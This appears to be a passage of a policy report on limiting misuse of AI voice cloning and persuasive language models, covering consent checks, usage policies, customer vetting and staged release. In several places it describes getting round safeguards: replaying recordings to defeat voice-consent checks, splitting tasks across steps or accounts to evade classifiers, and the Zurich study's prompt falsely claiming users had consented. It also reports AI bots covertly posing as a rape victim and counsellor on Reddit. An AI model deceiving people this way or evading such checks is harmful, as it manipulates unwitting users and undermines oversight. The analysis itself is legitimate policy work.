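Resemble AI's check was also weak. Researchers got past it by playing a recording from a computer, so NBC Miami counted five services with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Descript's statement was harder to fake without a clone from another service, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that Consumer Reports considered even this easy to bypass. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address to open an account.

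Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the Consumer Reports review covered only six companies, relied partly on what they reported about themselves and didn't get replies from all of them. Consumer Reports also chose the companies for their variety, so "four out of six" isn't an estimate for the whole market. But one successful clone shows that a service will copy a voice without permission. The test didn't measure how many customers abuse this, and the companies may have changed their checks since.

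Consumer Reports recommended that companies have speakers read a unique script, which would be a stronger check than a fixed sentence because nobody could prepare the recording in advance. It also recommended collecting customers' credit card details, watermarking audio, blocking the voices of influential people and scanning scripts for phrases common in fraud. Companies could go further and supervise cloning themselves instead of selling it as a do-it-yourself product.

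### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call that used a copy of President Biden's voice. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the call included his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats not to vote in the primary. The calls displayed a false caller ID.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, hired a magician, Paul Carpenter, to make the recording. Carpenter used ElevenLabs and said the work took about 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. He also said he believed Biden's campaign had authorised it. If so, he could have ticked a box confirming he had permission without meaning to lie.

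| Control | Would it have stopped this recording? | Would it have helped to trace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | No | Hardly |
| Spoken consent matched to the sample | Very probably, because Biden would have had to take part | Yes, if the company kept the recording |
| List of blocked voices | Yes, if Biden was on it and the software recognised him | Perhaps, through a record of the attempt |
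| Vetted customers and approved purposes | Probably, because a freelance magician would be unlikely to qualify | Yes |
| Preset voices only | Yes | No |
| Scanning for phrases common in fraud | Doubtful, because the message was about voting | Perhaps |
| Credit card details | No | Yes |
| Watermark | No, unless phone companies checked calls for it | Yes |

The controls that would have stopped the recording on ElevenLabs would not have applied to other websites, and Carpenter might have tried one of those instead. ElevenLabs began blocking copies of some American and British politicians' voices in 2024. But four months after the robocall, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to create the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools and concluded that such tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

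A list of famous people whose voices can't be cloned protects those whom human impressionists could already imitate. Kramer, for example, could perhaps have hired a comedian to play Biden. Cloning adds more to frauds in which a caller poses as the victim's grandson, because hardly anyone can hire an impressionist who sounds convincingly like him. A list of politicians won't prevent those frauds, but a consent check protects private people too.

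After the calls, investigators relied largely on the phone system. The FCC (2024), the American telecoms regulator, worked with New Hampshire's attorney general and the Industry Traceback Group, which traces illegal calls. Within days, Pindrop, an audio security company, announced which speech software had produced the voice. ElevenLabs closed Carpenter's account, which could prevent him from making more recordings there but couldn't recall the one he had already made.

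The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, for the false caller ID rather than the voice clone. The commission also fined a telecoms company that had carried the calls, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Kramer said the stunt had cost him $500. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that existing law bans cloned voices in robocalls, but the ban does not stop companies from selling the cloning tools.

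It is unclear how much harm the robocall did. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied it had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. The call may still have kept some of Biden's supporters at home. The case is better evidence of how easily someone could copy a president's voice than of the call's effect on voters.

### Why voice is easier to restrict than text

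A voice belongs to someone, so a company can ask that person for permission and compare two recordings to confirm that the voices match. There is no equivalent check for text such as an op-ed against a hospital closure, so a developer has to look into the customer's identity and purpose, which is harder.

Most customers also lose little when cloning is restricted. A restaurant that wants software to take bookings can use any pleasant voice, and OpenAI's *Text to speech* lists 13 for its speech API. Suppose a consent check stops 80% of clones made without permission and 2% of those made with permission. If the average effects are the same for both groups, the check's Targetedness Ratio, Anderljung and Hazell's term, is 40. The better of the two text rules in the earlier example had a ratio of 10.

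Preset voices don't suit everyone. Video producers who want to speak to foreign audiences in their own voices need a clone, but they can easily record their consent. Someone who has already lost her speech, like the patient with the brain tumour, may be unable to read the consent sentence aloud, so a strict check could exclude the people who would benefit most. A developer could make exceptions when a hospital vouches for a patient, but staff would have to review individual cases.

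A consent check also doesn't address persuasion by a voice that isn't copied from a real person. The insurer's chatbot could make its late-night sales pitch to the grieving woman in a warm preset voice, without impersonating anyone. Restricting cloning addresses deception by impersonation, but not the other ways a speech model can influence people.

Open-weight voice models weaken the advantage further, and Microsoft itself released one. VibeVoice-TTS, published on August 25, 2025, could generate up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft removed the code within eleven days. Its *VibeVoice* (2025) says the company found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but doesn't describe what they did.

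The withdrawal came too late to recall the model, because users had already made a backup on GitHub (2025), a code-sharing site, by September 4. In August 2026, a version of the larger model was still available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with instructions for giving each speaker a voice by supplying a recording. Microsoft's page still lists the weights of a smaller version, although the company has disabled the demonstration.

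Microsoft's cloud customers must register, justify their purpose and submit a spoken statement before they can copy a voice, while anyone with a copy of VibeVoice and suitable hardware needs only a recording. Claburn reported in The Register that the Consumer Reports reviewer accepted that open-source cloning software complicates the case for controls on companies. Those controls may still stop someone like Carpenter, who wanted a recording from a website in 20 minutes, but a fraud ring planning hundreds of calls has much more reason to learn to run the software itself.

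## Identity checks, banned uses and approved customers

Text has no equivalent of the consent check for voices, so a developer has to rely on what it knows about its customers. It can question them before they start using the model, or it can publish rules and look for people who break them. OpenAI began with the first method for GPT-3 and had switched to the second by the end of 2022.

### The review of GPT-3 applications

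When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, every application had to pass a "production review" before going live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, how the developer would handle misuse, and who the end users were. An application was more likely to pass if it kept to one topic, limited the length of its output or had a person check the text. A form that OpenAI appears to have used for these reviews asked for a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website, but applicants could say they had none.

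OpenAI refused to support radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns. Its guidelines also banned applications that misled people into thinking a human had written the responses, according to an answer to Harish's forum question, *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that in February 2021 the company clarified that it did not allow tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. That rule hindered bot networks, but also harmless uses, such as helping a café owner announce her opening hours. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a developer asked whether the rule covered even a writing assistant that only improved the user's own text.

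OpenAI removed the API's waiting list in November 2021 but continued to review applications built on the API before they launched (OpenAI, 2021). It also banned content "attempting to influence the political process", which, read literally, would include a letter to a member of parliament.

By March 2021, the GPT-3 API had grown to serve more than 300 applications and produce 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reviewers could assess a developer's plan but could not read what the application went on to write.

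OpenAI also misjudged which kinds of misuse to prepare for. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people who had tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had expected political disinformation to be prominent, but much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of outputs to prevent long misleading articles. In a pilot study, these limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk.

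OpenAI said it ended the waiting list because it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. In October 2022, it let developers launch applications without waiting for approval. In November, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring.

OpenAI's retrospective does not report how many applications the reviewers rejected or whether approved applications caused less trouble, so it is unclear how much harm the reviews prevented. The reviews relied on applicants to describe their plans truthfully, so a scammer could apply by claiming to build a customer service bot. They also delayed honest developers with unusual ideas.

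### What the rules forbid now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply the same rules to their consumer products and their APIs. OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its services in October 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers its own apps, its API, and access through cloud companies. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require developers to follow the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which also governs the Gemini app. The rules differ between companies, especially on politics.

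| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a speech that a candidate will give | Allowed | Allowed if honest | Allowed if honest |
| Thousands of honest campaign emails to supporters | Banned, even if a person checks each one | No general ban | No general ban |
| A campaign's chatbot for voters | Banned | No general ban, but it must disclose that it is AI | No general ban |
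| Impersonating a real person | Banned | Banned, except clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
| Exploiting someone's vulnerability with true statements | Banned | Banned if abusive, or if it impairs decisions through manipulation | No specific rule |

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. People may use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech. They may not use it to mass-produce emails, posts or personalised advertisements, or to decide which voter should get which message. The rule applies to everyone, so a volunteer who generates a batch of posts about a vote on library funding breaks it, as a national party would. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give society time to get used to AI, but it has set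 no date for reconsidering them.

Anthropic used to have a similar ban on all campaign and lobbying content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users said the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, the company prohibited only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that targeted voters. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's election tests now include creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that a model should fulfil.

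The narrower rule, which bans only deception, looks better by Anderljung and Hazell's method, which compares how much misuse and how much good use a restriction prevents. Suppose a ban on all mass campaigning stops 90% of honest campaigns, because honest people tend to follow rules, but only 30% of deceptive ones. If the average effects are the same for both groups, its Targetedness Ratio is one-third. The ban is worthwhile only if deceptive campaigns do more than three times as much harm as honest ones do good. A ban on deception alone might also stop only 30% of deceptive campaigns, but it would hardly affect honest ones. But OpenAI's broader ban is easier to enforce, because staff can recognise a batch of campaign emails without knowing whether their claims are true.

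Rules against manipulation are harder to apply. The insurer's chatbot that told a grieving woman true things about funeral costs would probably break OpenAI's rule against exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Anthropic bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing decision-making, which could also cover the chatbot. Google's policy is mostly about deception, so it might not apply to true statements like the chatbot's.

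The rules are the same for apps and APIs, but some matter mainly to API customers. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each session or in the interface. The insurer could comply with a line at the top of the screen, which would tell the woman she was talking to an AI but not that someone had instructed it to sell her a policy in the week of her father's funeral.

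OpenAI and Anthropic can both relax their rules for particular customers. OpenAI considers exceptions case by case, looking at the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. These exceptions can allow valuable uses that the general rules would forbid, but the public has to trust each company's judgement about who deserves one.

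### Enforcing the rules

OpenAI began checking the identity of some API customers in 2025. An organisation that wanted to use the most advanced models had to submit a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, Singh reported in Business Standard. OpenAI may now also ask for a company's legal name, address and tax details, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*.

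These checks make it harder for a banned customer to return, since one ID can verify only about four organisations a year. But they don't reveal what the customer intends to do. A registered company can commit fraud, and a swindler can pay somebody else to submit an ID. The checks can also exclude honest customers. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complains of passing the identity check and still being refused access, with no explanation or second attempt.

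OpenAI identifies the people using a customer's application by codes that the customer attaches to requests, though these codes help little when the customer is the one committing fraud. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advise customers to scramble usernames or email addresses into codes that don't reveal who the users are, but do not require them to send codes. If OpenAI suspects one of these users of abuse, it can delay the model's response while it runs more checks, or block that user without cutting off the whole application, according to its *Safety checks*.

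Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time. They do not detect misuse, so they slow down both a spammer and a hospital that wants to remind all its patients about flu vaccinations. OpenAI found that limits intended to curb spam and misleading content also helped customers control their spending.

Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check requests and responses for signs of a violation. Early filters could be crude. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 warned that a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat might break its rules. Better classifiers take more context into account, but *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that people can evade classifiers based on language models by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps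 or spreading it over several accounts.

Even an accurate classifier would create a lot of work for staff. In the earlier example of 10,000 good uses and 10 misuses, a classifier that caught 90% of the misuses and wrongly flagged 1% of the good uses would produce 109 warnings, 100 of them about honest users. If each misuse did 200 times as much harm as a good use did good, blocking everything flagged would still be worthwhile. But a classifier is unlikely to be that accurate when a propagandist's op-ed has the same words as an honest citizen's.

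Anthropic tests how its models respond to election requests with 300 harmful prompts and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Their scores were lower, at 94% and 90%, in simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step methods of influence operations. These results don't include the effect of the additional monitoring that Anthropic uses after release. They also depend on what the tester counts as harmful, which is easier to decide when a user asks for false voting dates than when a user asks for a well-argued post that will be one of many.

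Staff can use logs to investigate patterns that a classifier misses, but how much a developer records can depend on the customer's contract. Google's *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API provide for keeping prompts and outputs for 55 days. On its cloud service, Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days if the customer uses the standard online terms. Customers with a Master Agreement, a separate contract, are exempt from this logging by default. These customers may well be easier to identify and sue than an anonymous swindler, but Google would have fewer records if one of them ran a persuasive chatbot. Google has stricter rules for some powerful models from other companies, including Claude Mythos and GPT Astra, and normally logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days.

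When Google finds a violation by a Gemini API customer, it may email the customer, limit or suspend access, or close the account. Customers can appeal a suspension or closure. A warning or temporary limit is a sensible response to an ambiguous case of persuasion, since the customer may have a good explanation.

### Approved customers in biology and cybersecurity

Developers still review some customers in advance, but mostly for specialised models or for versions with fewer restrictions. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to organisations approved for its Rosalind Research programme. Only authorised users can work with it, and only on their organisation's internal research.

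OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models for defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and offers specially trained models that can also carry out test attacks in explicitly authorised engagements. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which can reproduce a vulnerability in an authorised test environment and check that a fix works.

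Anthropic also has verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, through which customers can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. In the general method described by the Frontier Model Forum, the developer checks a customer's identity, trustworthiness and intended use, and may require good security so that nobody can steal the access. Everyone else can still use the ordinary model.

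These programmes are a much smaller burden than OpenAI's old reviews because only people who want help with more dangerous work have to explain themselves. A biology teacher can ask an ordinary model about proteins without approval, and a small business can ask how to secure its website.

### Vetting customers for persuasion

Anyone setting up a similar programme for persuasion would first have to decide what approved customers could do that others could not. A security tester needs a model that will attack a computer, because an attack can reveal a weakness before a criminal finds it. A charity that wants a clear and moving letter to donors can already get one from an ordinary model, and doesn't need a model that will deceive them. Reserving good writing for approved customers would affect nearly everyone who uses a language model at work.

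Providers would also find it hard to tell which customers to approve. Security firms have professional histories and clients who can confirm that they hired them, whereas people with honest reasons to persuade range from advertisers, campaigners and health agencies to someone appealing against a parking fine. A professional background is weak evidence of honest intent, since advertising agencies and political consultants have run misleading campaigns. Steve Kramer, who commissioned the fake Biden robocall, was an experienced consultant and might have passed a check of his profession.

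Access conditions are also harder to apply to persuasion. OpenAI can restrict GPT-6 Rosalind to internal research, but persuasive writing is usually meant for people outside the organisation. In cybersecurity, the owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it, but a health agency can't ask every parent for permission before recommending a vaccine. If it needed their consent, it would mostly reach parents who were already interested.

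Vetting would also give developers political power. If OpenAI approved one party for personalised campaigning and rejected another, it could affect an election even if both decisions were fair. Large organisations would also find it easier to apply and wait for an answer than a tenants' group with three volunteers would. OpenAI's current ban on mass campaigning at least applies equally to both parties and the tenants' group.

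Vetting makes more sense for a narrower function, such as an automated system that starts private conversations with thousands of strangers. A developer could require the customer to name the sponsor, explain where it got people's contact details, disclose that the messages come from AI and keep records of complaints. The developer could check most of this without judging whether the arguments were manipulative. Ordinary copywriting would remain available without vetting, and the review would cover the kind of access that helps a fraudster most.

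### Persuasion that corrects false beliefs

Limits on persuasion can block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could change the minds of people who believed in conspiracy theories. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to persuade them that they were wrong by answering that evidence in a three-round conversation. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

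The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and the rest misleading.

The researchers paid the participants, who had agreed to talk to an AI. Outside a study, committed believers might refuse such a conversation or distrust a chatbot from a large company. Most participants still leaned towards believing the theory afterwards. But even a modest lasting effect is impressive, because many psychologists had thought these beliefs were almost immune to evidence.

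Some of the restrictions discussed so far would have prevented this result. A ban on personalised persuasion would have stopped the chatbot from answering each person's evidence, and a tight limit on length would have left it less room to do so. OpenAI's campaigning rule is less of an obstacle, because most conspiracy theories don't involve a candidate or party. But some participants believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, and a public chatbot that argued against this might appear to support one side. OpenAI's definition of campaigning includes implied support.

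The same ability can spread conspiracy theories. In later experiments by Costello and other colleagues, GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. This is a reason to restrict false claims rather than persuasion in general, but an operator who controls the system prompt can leave that instruction out.

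### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They secretly posted AI-written arguments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its persuasion test, and told the forum in April 2025. *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (Moure and Strauss, 2025) describes how the system searched people's past posts for clues about their background and wrote the reply most likely to persuade them. Some of the accounts had false identities, and the forum's moderators found comments written as if by a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

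The researchers reported that their bots "surpass human performance substantially", changing people's minds at three to six times the usual rate for human replies. If correct, this is important evidence because the users were real people who hadn't signed up for a study. However, they had asked others to change their minds, so the bots didn't have to get their attention first. The forum is also unusual in that users publicly acknowledge persuasive replies. The university said the researchers would not publish the findings, which makes the result hard to verify.

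The dispute was mostly about ethics. The researchers argued that people had to be unaware of the experiment for it to be realistic, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The moderators replied that the forum banned undisclosed AI content and that its users had not volunteered to be research subjects. Reddit threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

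An identity check would not have stopped this project, because the researchers worked at a respected university and had a plausible scientific purpose. In one prompt, they also falsely told the model that the Reddit users had given informed consent, and said that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. A model or classifier that saw only this prompt could not have detected the false claim.

A condition borrowed from cybersecurity, where testers must have authorisation for an attack, might have worked better. If a developer had asked for proof that the forum's owner had authorised the experiment, the researchers would have had none. This condition would not protect people from a forum owner who didn't care about them, but authorisation would be easier to check than a researcher's intentions.

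The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without experimenting on the forum's users. OpenAI's method was more respectful, but it didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The experiment by Velez and colleagues was a compromise, because its participants had signed up for a study but didn't know their assistant would try to persuade them. Such experiments cost more and are slightly less realistic, but people can choose whether to take part.

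### What outside researchers lose

When a developer closes access to a model, outside researchers need the company's approval to study it. In 2020, OpenAI received tens of thousands of applications for its academic programme but began with very few researchers. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so someone who wanted to study political persuasion would have had to wait.

Rules against misuse can also discourage research on misuse. OpenAI now bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for deliberately bypassing its safeguards. A researcher testing whether a model will help deceive voters may therefore need permission from the company that makes it. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* offers subsidised access for some research, but also says the company may take action to protect its users when a publication concerns security or misuse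 of the API.

Some of these conditions are reasonable, since a paper could teach scammers a method that works. But a developer also wants to avoid bad publicity, and outsiders can't easily tell which concern led to a refusal. A rejected researcher can study an open-weight model instead, though the results may not apply to the one that millions of people use. Limited access also makes errors harder to find, because a second team can repeat an experiment only if the developer gives it access too.

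## What a delay in release is meant to achieve

Customers and researchers lose less from a restriction that ends after a few months than from a permanent one. But a delay only postpones harm unless somebody uses the time to make the release safer. Solaiman describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious use and study possible harms, and notes that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release in 2019 so that there was time to test it for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adjust to language models.

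### GPT-2's nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and fake social media posts. These worries are mostly about producing plausible text cheaply and in bulk. The model sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and OpenAI had not tested whether its writing could change anyone's mind.

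OpenAI called its decision to delay release an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model, but thought the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. In May, it adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could assess each before the next. Selected partners could study the two largest versions in the meantime.

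| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears about fake news, impersonation and spam |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already build a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

At each stage OpenAI published the weights, so it could stop the process but couldn't take anything back.

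Research by OpenAI's partners tested some of the fears by measuring how credible people found GPT-2's writing. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the result partly reflects human selection. In a later Cornell survey, people gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

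This reasoning about marginal risk is sound, because the 774-million version was already public. However, a developer that compares each version only with the previous one could eventually release a model that it would have refused to release in one step. The full model's lead over the 355-million version was 0.84 points, more than four times its lead over the 774-million version. Credibility is also a limited measure of persuasion, since a reader can believe an article is genuine and still disagree with it.

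Another partner, a centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no evidence that anyone had done so. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to interest criminals. OpenAI expected more misuse once such models wrote more reliably.

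OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August, the company had estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a forum gets a million posts, and a model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and model posts would catch 9,500 of the model's posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 of the model's posts and flag 990 by people.

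Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling built their own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They published the weights, arguing that many others could do the same and that large models were the best tool for detecting generated text. A swindler would have found it harder to build such a model, because Google provided the students' computing and they adapted code from Grover, a model other researchers had built to generate fake news. However, after the weights were published, a swindler could use the students' model instead of building one.

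Their work also showed that OpenAI's secrecy had deprived other researchers of data they wanted. The students' reconstruction of GPT-2's training data still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

The delay had some effect on other developers. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published a model of the full size. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged release themselves. By November, however, larger models were public, so the last few months of delay could have prevented little misuse. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

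MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI considered staged release and research partnerships worth repeating because they had helped it anticipate malicious uses. The research from these partnerships is the best-documented benefit of the delay. There is much less evidence that society used the nine months to adjust.

### A head start for defenders

A delay can do more if some people get the model early and use it to protect themselves. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, it has time alone with it to remove flaws before an attack can begin. Liability for the harm determines how hard the bank works during that time.

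Making the bank liable for all the harm is not always best. A bank that is liable for more will repair more, but the attacker expects this and hurries, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer delay in release justifies liability that is at least as high, because the bank can make more of its repairs before the attacker gets the model. If the bank has little exposure to begin with, a long enough delay makes full liability best. But the delay also keeps the model from other people, and what they lose by waiting can justify a shorter delay and only partial liability.

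The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately, depending on these downsides. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case for a short period of staged access. If AI gets better at finding flaws for both sides, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, though the period need not be longer.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the three outcomes can arise. It is much simpler than Gans's model and leaves out the attacker's haste and the bank's spending. A bank has 100 flaws, and each one that remains on release day causes £1 million of expected harm. The AI model will be useful for 12 months, and other customers lose some of its value each month they wait. The table gives the total cost of harm and waiting in millions of pounds.

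| Window | Bank repairs half its remaining flaws each month; waiting costs £10m a month | Same repairs; waiting costs £60m a month | No repairs possible; waiting costs £5m a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | **100** | 100 |
| 1 month | 60 | 110 | 105 |
| 2 months | 45 | 145 | 110 |
| 3 months | **42.5** | 192.5 | 115 |
| 4 months | 46.3 | 246.3 | 120 |
| Never released | 120 | 720 | **60** |

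In the first case, a three-month window is best. In the second, the model is so valuable to others that the developer should release it immediately. In the third, withholding the model costs least, although immediate release would be best if waiting cost more than about £8.3 million a month. A temporary delay would never be best in the third case, because it adds a cost without removing any flaws.

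Liability also matters in this illustration, because a bank with little to lose from a break-in might repair only a fifth of its remaining flaws each month. After three months it would still have about 51 flaws, instead of 12 or 13.

Gans focuses on the bank and the attacker. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds the AI developer as a player that moves first by committing to a release policy that determines both sides' access. The developer has to balance public welfare against its own commercial interests, and the two may favour different windows.

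Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026 through Project Glasswing. It let selected firms use its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, while other firms and independent researchers had no access. CFOtech UK reported that Anthropic and around fifty partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. People still have to do much of the work after a flaw is found, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that this can limit the overall benefit. Disclosing more flaws could also help attackers exploit those not yet repaired.

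### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Concern about hacking also led the US government to become involved in a staged release in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners and knew who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The government's request followed talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office. OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

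OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with roughly 20 partners on June 26 and opened it to the public on July 9, Quartz (2026) reported. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluated the model between those dates. Officials' reported concerns included coding and biology, but not persuasion. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* noted that the authorities had not publicly confirmed their approval.

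OpenAI used the 13-day preview largely to test its safeguards, including whether they would interfere with honest security work. A developer can do that within a couple of weeks. Giving defenders time to fix their systems is a more ambitious aim, and twenty organisations could not have repaired much of the world's software in that time.

The preview was available through the API and the coding tool Codex, with ChatGPT to follow. OpenAI had released deep research in the opposite order, adding it to the API nearly five months after ChatGPT. Starting with an API can be sensible when the risk is hacking, because trusted organisations that build and test software have good uses for it, but opening one to anonymous customers first would be a poor choice when the risk is automated fraud.

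OpenAI said government-controlled access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan saw an informal licensing system emerging, and warned that such a system could discriminate between companies if it had no published criteria or appeals. Government control of access to a persuasive model would be more troubling, because officials could decide whether their political opponents got access.

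### Preparing people for persuasion

Delaying a release works for software vulnerabilities because defenders can use the time to fix them, and the fixes last. No similar fix can protect people from manipulation through a moving story or feigned friendship.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noted that both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its delay "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month. A month can be enough for software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Social weaknesses are harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the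 example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. That habit is too useful to give up.

Shevlane and Dafoe use this difference to argue that openness helps defenders less in AI than in software. The difference also weakens the case for a delay. If people can't usefully prepare, neither early publication nor waiting helps them. The developer should then choose between immediate release and a lasting restriction, as in the third case in the table.

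Detectors are unlikely to be enough. OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector knowing this would also help people evade it, and expected detection to get harder as models grew. Grover's developers found that text that had already evaded their detector was harder to catch, unless they retrained the detector on many examples of it. To detect cloned voices, a phone company might have to monitor everyone's calls. Honest people also write with AI, so even a perfect detector would flag a doctor's AI-written vaccine leaflet as well as a scam letter.

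Changes to platforms and payment systems are more like a software patch, because one company can protect millions of people at once. A social network could limit how many strangers a new account may message. A bank could hold large payments to unfamiliar recipients for a day, and an employer could require staff to call the chief executive back on a known number before sending money. These measures would make persuasion less profitable for criminals, although people would be as easy to persuade as before.

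However, companies can take these steps without waiting for a new model. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that fraudsters already target people with widely available AI, and that financial institutions had been slow to respond. Delaying the next model would help only if it led them to act sooner. Gans's point about liability may apply here, since a bank that has to refund defrauded customers has more reason to act during the delay.

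Disclosure rules could be ready before a release, and would address cases where people don't know they are talking to an AI. But scammers would ignore the rules, and an AI can still persuade people who know what it is. Participants in the conspiracy experiment had agreed to talk to an AI, and many still became less certain of their theory.

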